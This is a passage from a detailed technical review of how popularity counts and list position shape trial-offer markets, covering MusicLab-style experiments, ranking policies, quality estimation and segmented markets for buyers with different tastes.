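Short experiments can also make r look smaller than it is. Krumme and colleagues fitted MusicLab with a weight of a + d, a song's appeal plus its downloads, which is the case r = 1. As long as appeal is a large part of that sum, a 1 per cent increase in downloads raises the weight by much less than 1 per cent. For an average song at the end of the experiment, the weight rose by just under 0.5 per cent in the grid and about 0.8 per cent in the sorted column. A researcher who estimated r from downloads alone would therefore have found roughly 0.5 or 0.8, even though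 r is 1 in the long run in this model.

### When popularity decides what people see

Van de Rijt ran one more version of the experiment, in which popularity controlled which options people could choose. The software linked each newcomer to two random earlier participants and showed only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the newcomer had no choice to make and the software recorded that option again.

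Some algebra shows why this matters. Let c be the probability that a person who sees both options picks the inferior one. The next recorded choice is then the inferior option with probability x² + 2x(1 − x)c, which exceeds its current share x by

x(1 − x)(2c − 1)

This has the same form as the share equation for two items at r = 1. The inferior option dies out if c stays below one half and takes everything if c stays above one half. Exposure in proportion to popularity is enough to produce a full takeover, even if people ignore the counts.

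The inferior option locked in for two of the seven questions. People who saw both options chose it 53.6 per cent of the time in the election question and 55.1 per cent in the green technology question, compared with 39.6 and 31.0 per cent in the control group. With 550 observations for each question, only the 55.1 per cent figure is clearly above one half. Chance could have produced the election result through a slow drift in the wrong direction.

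Van de Rijt concludes that bad options stay on top mainly because people can't easily reach the alternatives, and much less because they like to follow a crowd. These two causes are harder to separate in a trial-offer market. A visitor who plays one song out of 48 hasn't rejected the other 47, so a count that influences which song she tries also limits what she hears.

### Curves with a step in the middle

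The power model assumes a smooth response. Gelastopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the whole curve f(x) from three sets of experiments with two options each, including van de Rijt's. Many of the curves were fairly flat over most of their range but rose sharply where an option went from just under half of past choices to just over half. People seemed to care much more about which option was ahead than about the size of its lead.

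The paper calls the size of this step M, and writes d for the gap between the two options' chances when they are equally popular. If M is larger than d, an early lead for the less appealing option can become permanent. This condition predicted the results well on 55 questions. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial for 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded d, compared with 5 of the 26 where it didn't.

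These results should be read with caution because the main analysis used the same data to estimate the curves and to test the condition. A check on separate subsets gave largely consistent results but had little data. In one of the three experiments, the step was part of the design, since participants learned only whether Democrats or Republicans supported a statement more. In another, the longest trials had 100 people, and a lead at that point may not be permanent.

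No single value of r fits a curve like this. For two equal items, r is the slope of f at x = 0.5. A step is very steep in the middle and almost flat elsewhere, so an experiment near an even split would suggest a very large r, and one with lopsided counts would suggest a value close to 0. This may partly explain why published estimates disagree. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, contrasts social impact theory, which implies an exponent below 1, with a 2015 analysis of experimental data whose result was hard to distinguish from a straight line. It concludes that the estimates depend on the social context and the design of the experiment.

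A step also leads to a different kind of dominance, in which the less appealing option can stay ahead forever without taking the whole market. Suppose M is 0.2, d is 0.1 and the curve is otherwise flat. The less appealing option then attracts 55 per cent of choices when it leads and 35 per cent when it trails, and its share settles at one of those two numbers. By the paper's formula, the chance that it settles at 55 per cent is at least 13 per cent.

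*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) gives another example of a lasting lead without a takeover. Each customer chooses between two equal products by asking three randomly chosen earlier customers what they bought, then follows the majority with probability p and otherwise goes against it. An even split is stable until p reaches 5/6. Above that, one product takes a lasting lead, but it gets everything only if p = 1. At p = 0.9, it ends up with about 85 per cent of purchases, because one customer in ten still goes against the majority.

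Whether one item can take everything depends more on how people respond to an item with hardly any purchases than on how they respond when items are nearly tied. For a complete takeover, the unpopular item's chance of getting the next purchase must shrink at least in proportion to its share. In van de Rijt's main experiment, the option with only 7 per cent of the displayed choices still attracted about half of the first 100 people, so neither option could have come near a monopoly. But both options were easy to notice because there were only two, side by side. Nobody has measured how people respond to an item with few purchases in a list of dozens, where they may never see it.

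### Artificial readers

The most recent experiment in the MusicLab style used AI agents instead of people. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent could choose any number of papers to read in full. This choice resembles the trial step of the model, with an abstract in place of a song title. Each agent saw the papers in random order, so only the displayed counts could carry social influence.

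Ten worlds had 100 agents each, and the agents saw counts in five of them. The counts raised the average Gini coefficient from 0.753 to 0.844, and every world with counts was more unequal than every world without them. Agents who saw counts also chose fewer papers, 14.3 on average instead of 17.3. The worlds differed more from one another when agents saw counts, but the same papers did well in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

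These worlds were self-correcting by van de Rijt's test. A paper that was ten percentage points above its usual rate among the first ten agents was only about three points above it among the remaining 90. Without counts, the early advantage almost disappeared.

A second experiment, by Chupilkin, looks less reassuring. He took 20 papers of middling appeal and, in each of 20 new worlds, gave a random half of them five false selections. Agents chose a paper 60 per cent of the time when it had this head start and 14 per cent when it started at zero. The advantage showed no sign of fading, at 43 percentage points among the first five agents and 48 among the last five. But each world had only ten agents, and papers with five selections were competing with papers that had none, which gives little evidence of how agents would respond to 500 selections against 100. The agents were also all copies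 of one model, so they probably differ from one another much less than human readers do, and fewer of them may ignore a misleading count.

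## Fixed rankings compared with rankings that follow sales

Under a fixed ranking, the item with the highest visibility-weighted quality wins no matter how badly it starts. Many sites sort by sales instead, as MusicLab did in its second experiment. According to *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, sites use downloads and similar counts because quality is hard to measure, and they rely on good items becoming popular early, which makes them easier to find. This fails if an item becomes popular by luck and its position then keeps it popular.

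### Either item can win

In the two-item market, sorting by sales makes w depend on which item is ahead. While A leads, w is 0.24 for A and 0.20 for B. While B leads, w is 0.40 for B and 0.12 for A. In both cases the leader's stock grows faster on average, so the leader tends to extend its lead.

When B leads, it always has the higher w because it has both the higher quality and the better slot. When A leads, it has the higher w because the visibility ratio (2) exceeds the quality ratio (1.67), which is also why A can win under a fixed ranking. Either item can win whenever the visibility ratio exceeds the quality ratio. If A's quality were only 0.2, the quality ratio would be 2.5, and B would catch up even from the bottom slot and go on to win.

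This argument is only about average growth. It is hard to confirm with the differential equations used to prove the fixed-ranking theorem, because they require growth rates that change smoothly with the market shares. Sorting by sales makes the rates jump whenever two items swap places. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* applies the method only to static rankings. For two items with equal appeal, though, there is a short direct proof.

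Suppose A is one purchase ahead. As long as it leads, its stock is larger than B's, so the chance that the next purchase is of A is at least 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.20), or 0.545. A is therefore at least as likely to keep its lead as a random walk that starts one step above zero, and steps up with probability 0.545 and down with probability 0.455, is to stay above zero. This walk eventually reaches zero with probability 0.455/0.545, or 5/6, so A keeps its lead forever with probability at least 1/6. The same calculation for B gives a probability of at least 7/10.

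After every tie, the next purchase puts one item in the lead, and that item has at least a one-in-six chance of never being caught. With probability 1, therefore, the ties eventually stop. From then on the order never changes, so the fixed-ranking theorem applies and the leader's share tends to 1. Each item has a positive chance of being that leader.

A, the worse item, never wins under the quality ranking, but the same random walks show that it can win when the ranking follows sales. If each item's appeal is equivalent to many purchases and the site breaks ties with a coin toss, A takes the market in about 13 per cent of cases. If each appeal is equivalent to only one purchase, A wins at least 19 per cent of the time, because the first purchase doubles an item's stock.

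A site that sorts by sales but hides the counts can also keep the worse item, A, permanently on top. This again happens in 13 per cent of markets, but A's share then settles at only 54.5 per cent. If B ends up on top, its share settles at 76.9 per cent. So position alone can make a market unpredictable, but for one item to take the whole market, buyers must also see the counts.

In a longer list, the comparison between neighbouring songs matters most. An order sustains itself if w falls with every step down the list, but a song with a higher w than the one just above it will tend to catch up. When the best song is in the second or third slot of the 50-song list described earlier, its w is slightly higher than that of any song directly above it, so it can climb one place at a time.

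That climb can be so slow that a list whose visibility falls gradually keeps a worse song on top for as long as any real market lasts, even if the lock-in isn't permanent. Suppose a song of quality 0.6 is on top with ten times the stock of the best song, which is in second place. The top song's w is 0.498 and the best song's is 0.600. By the growth law, the best song's stock must grow about 760,000-fold before the two stocks are equal.

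### Sorting without visible counts

*Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* (Lerman and Hogg, 2014) tested the effect of position alone on recommendations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a list of 100 science stories and were asked to recommend the interesting ones. The page never showed how many recommendations a story had. The analysis covers 1,518 people, who recommended about nine stories each.

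Some participants saw the stories in a new random order. Others saw one arbitrary fixed order, or its reverse. For the rest, the site sorted the stories either by total recommendations or by how recently someone had recommended them. Lerman and Hogg ran two parallel worlds for each of the last two policies.

A story at the top of the page got about five times as much attention as one lower down. As a benchmark, the researchers used the share of people who recommended each story when the order was random. They called this share the story's appeal, but it combines appeal and quality, which are separate in the trial-offer model.

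| Order | Correlation between a story's votes and its benchmark | Correlation between the two worlds, best quarter of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.36 | not applicable |
| Reversed | 0.35 | not applicable |
| By popularity | 0.53 and 0.56 | 0.34 |
| By recency | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.81 |

The arbitrary fixed orders matched people's preferences worst, so fixing an order helps only if the order is good. Sorting by popularity did better, but the order hardly changed after the first 50 or so people. The two worlds sorted by popularity had the same level of inequality, but different stories did best in each. Among the best quarter of stories, the correlation between these two worlds was 0.34, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

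Ranking by recency worked better because the effect of a recommendation on position soon wears off. A new recommendation moves a story to the top whether it is the story's second or its fiftieth, and the story then sinks as people recommend others. Under the popularity ranking, every early recommendation counts permanently towards a story's position.

However, sorting by recency puts fewer good stories near the top. Under the popularity ranking, stories from the best fifth filled at least 40 per cent of the first 20 slots for most people. Most people in the recency condition saw fewer of these stories there. A random order would put them in about 20 per cent of those slots. A site's operators may therefore prefer recency if they want to learn what people like, or popularity if they want to show each visitor good stories immediately.

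The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of position somewhat. Lerman and Hogg left out more than 1,100 of the 2,643 people who finished the task, nearly all for recommending over 20 stories. Many of these people seemed careless, but someone who recommends almost everything is also hardly affected by the order. Each policy was tested in only two worlds, so the comparison of predictability is less certain than the difference between 0.34 and 0.81 suggests.

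In a follow-up, *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) added visible vote counts to the fixed and recency orders. They estimated that the counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position and its content did. The counts also tended to favour stories that already had an advantage, which widened the gaps.

People who saw counts opened the full text of fewer stories, and the stories they opened more often had high counts. They recommended 66 per cent of the stories they opened, compared with 50 per cent for people who saw no counts. Hogg and Lerman conclude that the counts changed people's judgement of the stories as well as their attention. Part of the increase could instead be because people who open fewer stories open only those they expect to like. If the counts do change people's judgement, the trial-offer model's assumption that an item's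 quality is independent of its count is false.

### Maximising the next sale

The performance ranking orders songs to maximise the next visitor's chance of buying (λ). It takes the counts into account but does not simply sort by them. Fifty songs have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, too many to check one by one. Abeliuk and colleagues proved that a platform can still find the best order quickly by treating the task as a known kind of assignment problem, in which each song gets one slot and the objective is a ratio of two sums.

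A simple way to solve it is to guess λ, sort the items by (a + d)(q − λ), and use the efficiency of the resulting order as the next guess, repeating until the order stops changing. In the earlier example with products of quality 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, a search that starts from the quality ranking swaps the top two products and then stops.

The performance ranking is better than the quality ranking for the first visitor but worse over two visitors. Van Hentenryck and colleagues calculate that it yields 0.946 expected purchases from the two visitors, compared with 0.975 for the quality ranking. The table shows where the difference comes from.

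| What the first visitor does | Probability, quality ranking | Second visitor then buys | Probability, performance ranking | Second visitor then buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the best product | 0.156 | 0.783 | 0.020 | 0.783 |
| Buys the middling product | 0.278 | 0.494 | 0.432 | 0.496 |
| Buys the worst product | 0.025 | 0.380 | 0.011 | 0.423 |
| Buys nothing | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.537 | 0.463 |

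One purchase raises the best product's stock from 0.01 to 1.01, and the next visitor then buys something with probability 0.783. The quality ranking makes this first purchase eight times as likely. The performance ranking doesn't account for this benefit because it is calculated for only the next visitor.

The quality ranking can also do much worse for the next visitor than the best possible ranking. Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove that its efficiency can be lower by a factor of up to v₁/vₙ, the visibility of the top slot divided by that of the bottom slot. This factor is 4 in their simulated list.

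Suppose the top two slots are equally visible and the third is a quarter as visible. A perfect product has an appeal of 1, a nearly worthless one has an appeal of 99, and a completely worthless one has almost no appeal. The quality ranking puts the appealing but nearly worthless product second, so only about 1 per cent of visitors buy anything. The performance ranking moves that product to the bottom, and about 4 per cent of visitors buy something.

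The two policies lead to the same result in the long run. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues prove in *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Optimization in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence* that the performance ranking is optimal and predictable in the limit, where the best item has the whole market. In the three-product example, this happens because the middling product belongs on top only while the attractive but bad product keeps λ below 0.5. Once the best product has made a sale, λ rises well above 0.5, and the platform no longer gains by steering visitors to the middling one.

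But the best product may have to wait an extremely long time for that sale. Suppose the middling product makes the first sale and quickly pulls ahead. With the alarm rates from the fixed-ranking proof, the best product typically makes its first sale after the middling one has sold roughly 200,000 copies under the quality ranking, or about 10⁶⁶ copies under the performance ranking, which leaves the middling product on top. The long-run guarantee therefore has no practical benefit for a product that starts with an appeal of a hundredth of a purchase, unless the platform makes it visible before it has sold.

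### Fifty simulated songs

Van Hentenryck and colleagues tested the performance, popularity and random rankings in the same 50-song simulations as the quality ranking, with 400 runs of 20,000 visitors for each ranking. The songs' qualities followed either a bell curve or a uniform distribution. Their appeals were either independent of quality or lowest for the best songs. The platform had to estimate the qualities during each run.

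On average, the quality and performance rankings led to similar numbers of downloads, and both led to clearly more than the popularity and random rankings. When the best songs had the lowest appeal, the quality ranking led to more downloads than the performance ranking. This fits the three-product example, where considering only the next visitor holds back a good product that few people would try.

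The policies differed even more in which song won. The best song won every run under the quality ranking, but the winner changed from run to run under the popularity ranking. Abeliuk and colleagues had earlier found that some songs of much lower quality became hits under the popularity ranking, and the best song had very few downloads in some runs.

Abeliuk and colleagues simulated the performance ranking. When appeal was independent of quality, the best song got about ten times as many downloads as the others. When the best songs had the lowest appeal, any of the top four could win. They explain that a better song "will be dominated" if its v × a × q is lower than that of a worse song. This is true early in the market, but the theorem they later proved implies that the best song eventually recovers. The simulations were too short to show this recovery, with only 20,000 visitors per run.

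The performance ranking also made the market more unequal than the popularity ranking did. An unequal market can be predictable, because a policy that reliably promotes the same song produces large inequality and little variation between runs.

These simulations compare the policies within the model and show how fast they work. They can't show that people behave as the model assumes, because the simulated visitors follow its formulas exactly. They also give the performance ranking an advantage by supplying the true appeal of every song and the true visibility of every slot. To use that ranking, a real platform would have to estimate these values as well as the songs' qualities, while the quality ranking needs only the order of the qualities.

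### Ten science stories in sixteen worlds

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues tested the quality ranking on people in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017). They recruited 1,621 unpaid volunteers through Google advertisements and showed each one ten science stories in a column. Each participant chose one story, read it and decided whether to recommend it. This procedure closely matches the single trial in the model.

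The researchers randomly assigned participants to four policies, each with four separate worlds of about 100 people. In two of the policies, a bar beside each story showed how many recommendations it had relative to the most popular story. They measured a story's quality by the share of its readers who recommended it.

| Policy | Bars shown | Participants | Average share of the top story | Gini coefficient |
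|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity ranking | Yes | 407 | 50% | 0.57 |
| Quality ranking with bars | Yes | 406 | 35% | 0.52 |
| Quality ranking without bars | No | 407 | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random ranking | No | 401 | 19% | 0.35 |

Inequality was highest under the popularity ranking, and it was higher under the quality ranking with bars than without them. The popularity ranking produced a different top story in each of its four worlds. In two of them, the top story was the first one anyone recommended. Under the quality ranking with bars, two stories of similar quality accounted for all four top spots.

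By MusicLab's measure, outcomes were significantly more unpredictable under the popularity ranking than under the quality ranking with bars (p < 0.01). Unpredictability under the quality ranking with bars did not differ significantly from that under the same ranking without bars (p = 0.20) or under the random ranking (p = 0.066).

These last two results don't show that the policies were equally predictable. The researchers calculated that detecting differences of the observed size would take 50 worlds per policy for the comparison without bars and 16 for the random ranking, but they had four. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment gives no strong evidence that a better ranking can remove unpredictability completely.

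The significant result is also less secure than its p-value implies, because the test treated overlapping pairs of worlds as separate observations, as did the analysis of Epstein and colleagues' picture experiment. The worlds were also small. With about 40 recommendations in each, ten equally popular stories' shares of recommendations would differ by about 5 percentage points between worlds by chance alone.

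The way the site estimated quality is a bigger problem. It combined the readings from all 16 worlds, so at any moment every quality-ranked world showed the same order. If a mediocre story went to the top after a few lucky recommendations, it did so in all of them at once. Each popularity world ranked stories by its own recommendations. Sharing an order makes worlds more alike even if the order has nothing to do with quality.

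Quality alone probably can't explain the result in this experiment, because the estimates were too noisy. All ten stories had final estimates between about 0.35 and 0.50. The standard error was about 12 percentage points after the first 160 participants, when a story had about 16 readers, and still about 4 points at the end. The order therefore depended partly on chance throughout, but the chance errors were the same in every quality-ranked world.

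A fairer test would estimate quality in each world only from that world's readers, or sort all the popularity worlds by their combined recommendations. The experiment shows that worlds with a shared, quality-based order are more predictable than worlds that each follow their own sales. It doesn't show how much of that benefit would remain on a real site, which has only one history to learn from. It also isn't a direct test of the fixed-ranking theorem, because the order kept changing as the quality estimates changed.

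The visibilities fit the lock-in argument. Under the random ranking, the top slot got about 30 per cent of the clicks, nearly four times the average of the other nine slots, while the best story was only about 1.4 times as good as the worst. A story that reached the top by luck therefore had a large advantage over most of its rivals, whatever its quality.

The experiment also gives some support to the model's separation of trying from buying. A story's recommendation rate did not differ detectably between positions or between policies. The test across positions is weak because each story had only about 16 readers per slot. The test across policies is more informative. If the bars had raised every story's rate from 50 to 66 per cent, as the counts seemed to do in Hogg and Lerman's experiment, at least one of the ten tests should have given a low p-value, but the lowest was 0.25. The two experiments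 may differ because of their tasks. Everyone in the 2017 experiment had to read exactly one story, while only about a quarter of Hogg and Lerman's participants opened any.

### Estimating quality when clicks depend on position

Sales are a biased measure of quality because an item in a good slot sells more. A platform that records both trials and purchases can instead estimate quality by dividing purchases by trials. Suppose 1,000 people try a song in the top slot and 300 download it, while 100 people try a song further down and 50 download it. The upper song has six times the downloads, but the lower one has the higher estimated quality, 0.5 against 0.3. Dividing by trials removes the effect of position on how many people try a song, as long as position doesn't also affect whether they download it after trying it.

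Van Hentenryck and colleagues combine m initial test trials with the later data:

estimated q = (purchases in the test + later purchases) / (m + later trials)

The standard error of this estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n), where n is the total number of trials. For a song with a quality of 0.8, it is 13 percentage points after 10 trials and 1.3 points after 1,000. The two best songs in the simulated list have qualities of 0.8 and 0.72. To tell them apart, the platform needs about 230 trials of each, enough to make the gap between them twice its standard error.

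When songs are ranked by estimated quality, overestimates are corrected faster than underestimates. A song that does too well in its test trials goes to a visible slot, where many people try it and its estimate soon falls. If a song does badly by chance, it goes to a less visible slot, and its estimate rises slowly because few people try it. The best song, with a quality of 0.8, has about a 3 per cent chance of getting five or fewer downloads from ten test trials. If that happened, a platform that ranks strictly by current estimates could undervalue the song for a long time.

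The task is harder if the platform sees only votes or purchases and doesn't know who looked at an item. Hogg and Lerman had this problem, because their participants could recommend a story from its summary alone. They modelled the chance of a vote for story s in position p as a product:

P(vote) = rₛ × vₚ

where rₛ is the chance that someone who looks at the story votes for it and vₚ is the chance that a visitor looks at that position.

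Votes from a single order are not enough to separate the two factors. If one story is always on top and gets a vote rate of 10 per cent, while another is always below it and gets 1 per cent, the difference could come entirely from the stories or entirely from the slots. Swapping the stories makes it possible to separate the two. If the first story's rate falls to 2 per cent in the lower slot and the second story's rises to 5 per cent in the upper one, the upper slot is five times as visible and the first story is twice as appealing.

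Hogg and Lerman used votes on 100 stories shown in random orders to estimate each story's appeal, r, and each slot's visibility, v. They chose the values that made the observed votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Since doubling every r and halving every v would leave the predicted votes unchanged, they fixed the visibility of the top slot at 1. They also assumed that visibility changes smoothly down the page and that stories have broadly similar appeal, so that the model would not fit random noise. Estimated appeal varied fivefold across stories, and the top slot received an estimated five times or so as much attention as the middle of the list.

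Many platforms can't randomise their lists freely. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) instead uses instrumental variables to estimate the effects of position and visible votes from ordinary site data. An instrument is something that changes an item's position or vote count but has no other effect on how people vote. The method's weak point is that the data alone can't fully confirm this last condition.

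If popularity changes people's judgement, a ranking meant to follow quality will partly follow sales, even if the platform divides purchases by trials or models the effect of position. Suppose a high download count raises a song's download rate from 0.50 to 0.66. The song will then rank above an unpopular one with a true quality of 0.60, and its higher position will bring it still more downloads. A platform could avoid this by estimating quality only from a small share of visitors who see the songs in random order without counts, although those visitors would get a worse list.

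## Whether a single winner serves buyers well

When a platform ranks its items by quality, the best item ends up with almost every purchase. Van Hentenryck and colleagues regard this outcome as optimal because efficiency, λ, is a weighted average of the items' qualities and so is highest when everyone tries the best item. Fewer visitors then try an item and decide not to buy it.

To conclude that a single winner serves buyers well, we need four premises. An item that more people buy after trying must also be better for them. Each item's quality must be the same for all buyers, so that one item is best for everyone. The platform must know those qualities, or at least how the items rank by quality. And purchases per visitor must be the right thing to maximise, regardless of who buys, what they buy and who gets the money.

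### What position and counts add under the quality ranking

If we grant these premises, both feedback channels help. Van Hentenryck and colleagues first prove that unequal visibility never lowers efficiency under the quality ranking. With past purchases included in a, the result is

Σᵢ vᵢaᵢqᵢ / Σᵢ vᵢaᵢ ≥ Σᵢ aᵢqᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

The right-hand side is the efficiency of a page on which every slot is equally visible. The quality ranking puts better items in more visible slots, which shifts trials from below-average items to above-average ones. In the two-item market with equal appeals, equally visible slots would produce 0.40 purchases per visitor, and putting B on top raises this to 0.433. Other orders can leave buyers worse off than equal visibility would. Putting A on top, for example, lowers the figure to 0.367.

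The result assumes that a higher position leads more people to try an item but doesn't change what they decide afterwards. *The Power of Rankings*, which analyses a field experiment at the travel site Expedia, supports this assumption. The order of the list affected which offers people looked into, but not whether they bought an offer after looking into it.

The second result is that the popularity signal never lowers the expected rate of purchases from one visitor to the next under the quality ranking. Write W for the sum of all the weights v(a + d), and Pⱼ for the chance that the present visitor buys item j. Such a purchase adds vⱼ to W and pulls λ towards qⱼ, so

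expected change in λ = Σⱼ Pⱼ × vⱼ(qⱼ − λ) / (W + vⱼ)

Purchases of above-average items raise λ, and purchases of below-average items lower it. Because λ is the average, these effects would cancel if every item gained weight in proportion to its present weight. But items with higher quality and visibility gain weight faster, and under the quality ranking the above-average items have more of both.

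Suppose B is ranked first and each item's appeal counts as much as one purchase. A purchase of B then raises the purchase rate λ from 0.433 to 0.46, while a purchase of A lowers it to 0.40. Because a purchase of B is over three times as likely, the expected rate rises to 0.439 for the second visitor, and it reaches 0.50 in the long run. The guarantee applies to the average over possible histories, so early purchases of A can still lower sales for a while.

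### Orders and signals that lower sales

*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* later credits Van Hentenryck and colleagues with proving that any static ranking benefits from the popularity signal. That claim is false, because with A on top the signal eventually lowers purchases per visitor from 0.367 to 0.30. The original proof requires the best items to be in the most visible slots, and putting A on top violates that condition.

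The decline can be hard to spot at first. If each appeal is worth one purchase, the expected rate for the second visitor is 0.3669, slightly above the first visitor's 0.3667. A site that tested the counts on a few visitors would see no harm.

For any fixed order, long-run purchases per visitor equal the quality of the winner, the item with the highest visibility-weighted quality, w. Showing counts therefore helps in the long run exactly when the winner's quality is higher than the purchases per visitor from the same list without counts. In the 50-song list, the order that makes the second-worst song win leads to 0.114 purchases per visitor, or about one for every nine people. Ranking by quality would lead to 0.8.

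The signal can also lower sales under the quality ranking if people respond to it less than proportionally. *Popularity Signals* gives an example with two equally visible products, of quality 1 and 0.4 and appeal 1 and 0.3. Without the signal, 77 per cent of visitors try the better product, and the site makes 0.86 purchases per visitor. With a signal exponent r of 0.5, the share who try the better product settles at 71 per cent, and purchases fall to 0.83 per visitor.

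The loss arises because the titles were already a good guide, making the better product 3.3 times as likely to be tried. With the counts, that ratio eventually becomes (1/0.4)^(r/(1 − r)), which is only 2.5 when r is 0.5. In this example, the signal helps only when r exceeds about 0.57.

When r is below 1, the quality ranking may not be the best fixed order. The same paper gives an example with r = 0.3 and products of quality 1, 0.261 and 0.002 in slots of visibility 1, 0.720 and 0.229. Under the quality ranking, purchases settle at 0.80 per visitor. Swapping the two weaker products raises this to 0.92.

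The gain comes from moving trials away from the middling product. In the second slot, that product attracts 26 per cent of trials, most of which end without a purchase. The swap cuts its share to 6 per cent, and the nearly worthless product attracts only 4 per cent in its new slot because it has so few sales. The paper's explanation is that a terrible neighbour makes the best product more appealing, but the model contains no such contrast. At r = 1 the swap would make no difference in the long run, since the best product would get all the trials anyway. Nobody has found a fast method that always finds the best fixed order when r is below 1.

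### Buyers of different types

The premise that everyone shares the same qualities is the least realistic of the four. Berbeglia and colleagues replace it with a mixed multinomial logit, in which visitors belong to K types and each type has its own appeals and qualities. If type k makes up a share sₖ of visitors, the chance that the next visitor tries item i is

Σₖ sₖ × vᵢ(aᵢₖ + dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(aⱼₖ + dⱼ)

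Each type of visitor follows an ordinary logit, but the population as a whole may not. If half the visitors in the earlier example try only ballads and half try only metal, a second ballad takes trials from the first ballad and none from the metal track, as common sense suggests. Berbeglia and colleagues cite McFadden and Train's theorem that mixed logits can approximate any model in which people maximise a partly random utility.

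All types see the same counts, and this determines the winner. As purchases accumulate, the counts swamp the differences in appeal, so every type tries the items in nearly the same proportions. The person trying an item is then effectively a random visitor, who buys it with probability

q̄ᵢ = Σₖ sₖqᵢₖ

This average replaces q in the single-winner theorem, so the item with the highest v × q̄ takes the market under any fixed ranking. The item with the highest average quality wins when items are sorted by q̄, which Berbeglia and colleagues call the average quality ranking.

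That item may be nobody's favourite. Suppose a site has equal numbers of ballad fans and metal fans, and three songs:

| Song | Ballad fans' quality | Metal fans' quality | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballad | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Metal track | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Pop song | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The pop song takes the whole market, and purchases per visitor approach 0.50. If each group had its own market, ballad fans would buy at a rate of 0.8 and metal fans at 0.7, for an average of 0.75. Both groups do worse in the shared market, which loses a third of the possible purchases.

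Whether the site should hide the counts depends on how much people can tell from the titles. Suppose the slots are equally visible, and each fan finds the song in his own genre x times as appealing as either of the others. Without counts, the site makes (0.75x + 0.5) / (x + 2) purchases per visitor, which exceeds the long-run rate of 0.50 with counts when x is more than 2. So if the titles make fans more than twice as likely to pick the song in their own genre as either of the others, the counts do harm in the long run, because they lead fans to follow the crowd instead of their own good guesses.

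Berbeglia and colleagues prove a limit on the harm. Under the average quality ranking, hiding the counts can multiply purchases by at most K, the number of types. Type k can contribute at most sₖ times its favourite's quality to purchases per visitor. This amount is one of the terms in the favourite's average quality, so it cannot exceed the highest average quality on the site, which is the long-run purchase rate when counts are shown. The K types together therefore contribute at most K times that rate.

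A site can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose there are three equal groups, each of which always buys one particular product and never any other, and the titles lead each group to its own product. Everyone buys if the site hides the counts, but if it shows them, everyone eventually tries the same product and two-thirds leave with nothing. If the titles instead steer each group away from its own product, almost nobody buys without counts, and showing them raises the share who buy to one-third.

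The average can also rise while some buyers become worse off. In the three-song example, once the share of ballad fans passes 62.5 per cent, the ballad has a higher average quality than the pop song and becomes the winner. Purchases per visitor rise slightly, so a platform that looked only at total sales would see an improvement, even though the metal fans' purchase rate falls from 0.5 to 0.

In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested how pooled ratings work for people with different tastes. Participants chose between a safe payment and one of two quizzes about famous people and characters, which paid according to performance. In some markets, one quiz was easier for everybody. In others, people under 30 did better on one quiz and people over 50 on the other. They ran 14 separate sequences of 30 people for each design. Participants saw the average star rating and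 the number of ratings from earlier participants in their sequence.

Ratings raised earnings when one quiz was easier for everybody. When the easier quiz differed by age group, ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money towards the group whose easier quiz was rated higher. The ages of the first few participants influenced which quiz that was. Showing each age group only its own ratings restored the gain, but withholding ratings until a quiz had five did not.

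These markets had only two quizzes and showed star ratings instead of sales counts, so they do not test the theorem about the winner. They do support the point that a pooled signal helps people with shared tastes but can only shift benefits from some people to others when tastes differ.

### A separate market for each type

As a remedy, Berbeglia and colleagues propose showing each type of buyer its own quality ranking, with counts of purchases by that type alone. Each segment then behaves like a market with a single type, and the best item for that type wins. In the long run, buyers make at least as many purchases on the segmented site as on one with the average quality ranking and shared counts, and at most K times as many, where K is the number of types.

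The preprint simulated 50 products and two equally large types of visitor. When the types had opposite tastes, segmentation produced almost twice as many purchases as the shared market in one setting, close to the maximum. The preprint's account of the other policies is less reliable. It reports that shared counts lowered sales when appeal ran against taste and raised them when appeal matched taste, but its model implies the reverse. With qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, visitors who saw no counts would buy about a third of the time when appeal ran against taste and two-thirds of the time when it matched, and shared counts would bring both figures to about a half. The preprint may have swapped the labels.

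Segmentation slows each market down because each purchase adds to only one group's count. With K equal groups, the site needs about K times as many visitors for each market to reach the same stage. The platform must also estimate each item's quality separately for each group. In one of the simulations, the shared market was ahead early on for this reason.

Melbourne Business School's *One size doesn't fit all for online sales, research shows* reports that Gerardo Berbeglia, one of the researchers, expects the work to be more useful to emerging retailers than to industry leaders. But emerging retailers have the fewest purchases to divide.

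The platform also has to know who belongs to which type. Suppose it puts a random fifth of the ballad fans in the metal market and a fifth of the metal fans in the ballad market. The ballad and the metal track still win their markets, and purchases per visitor tend to 0.60, compared with 0.50 in a shared market. But the misplaced fifth buy nothing, whereas half of them would have bought the pop song in a shared market. One simple solution is to let people choose their own market. Berbeglia and colleagues point to Booking.com, which let users sort hotels by the scores of couples, families or solo travellers.

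When all visitors are of one type, the platform can quickly calculate the order that maximises the next visitor's chance of buying. With two types, the problem is NP-hard, even if the platform has perfect information about the types and they have the same qualities and differ only in appeal. This means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Segmentation avoids the difficulty because the platform can sort each group's list separately.

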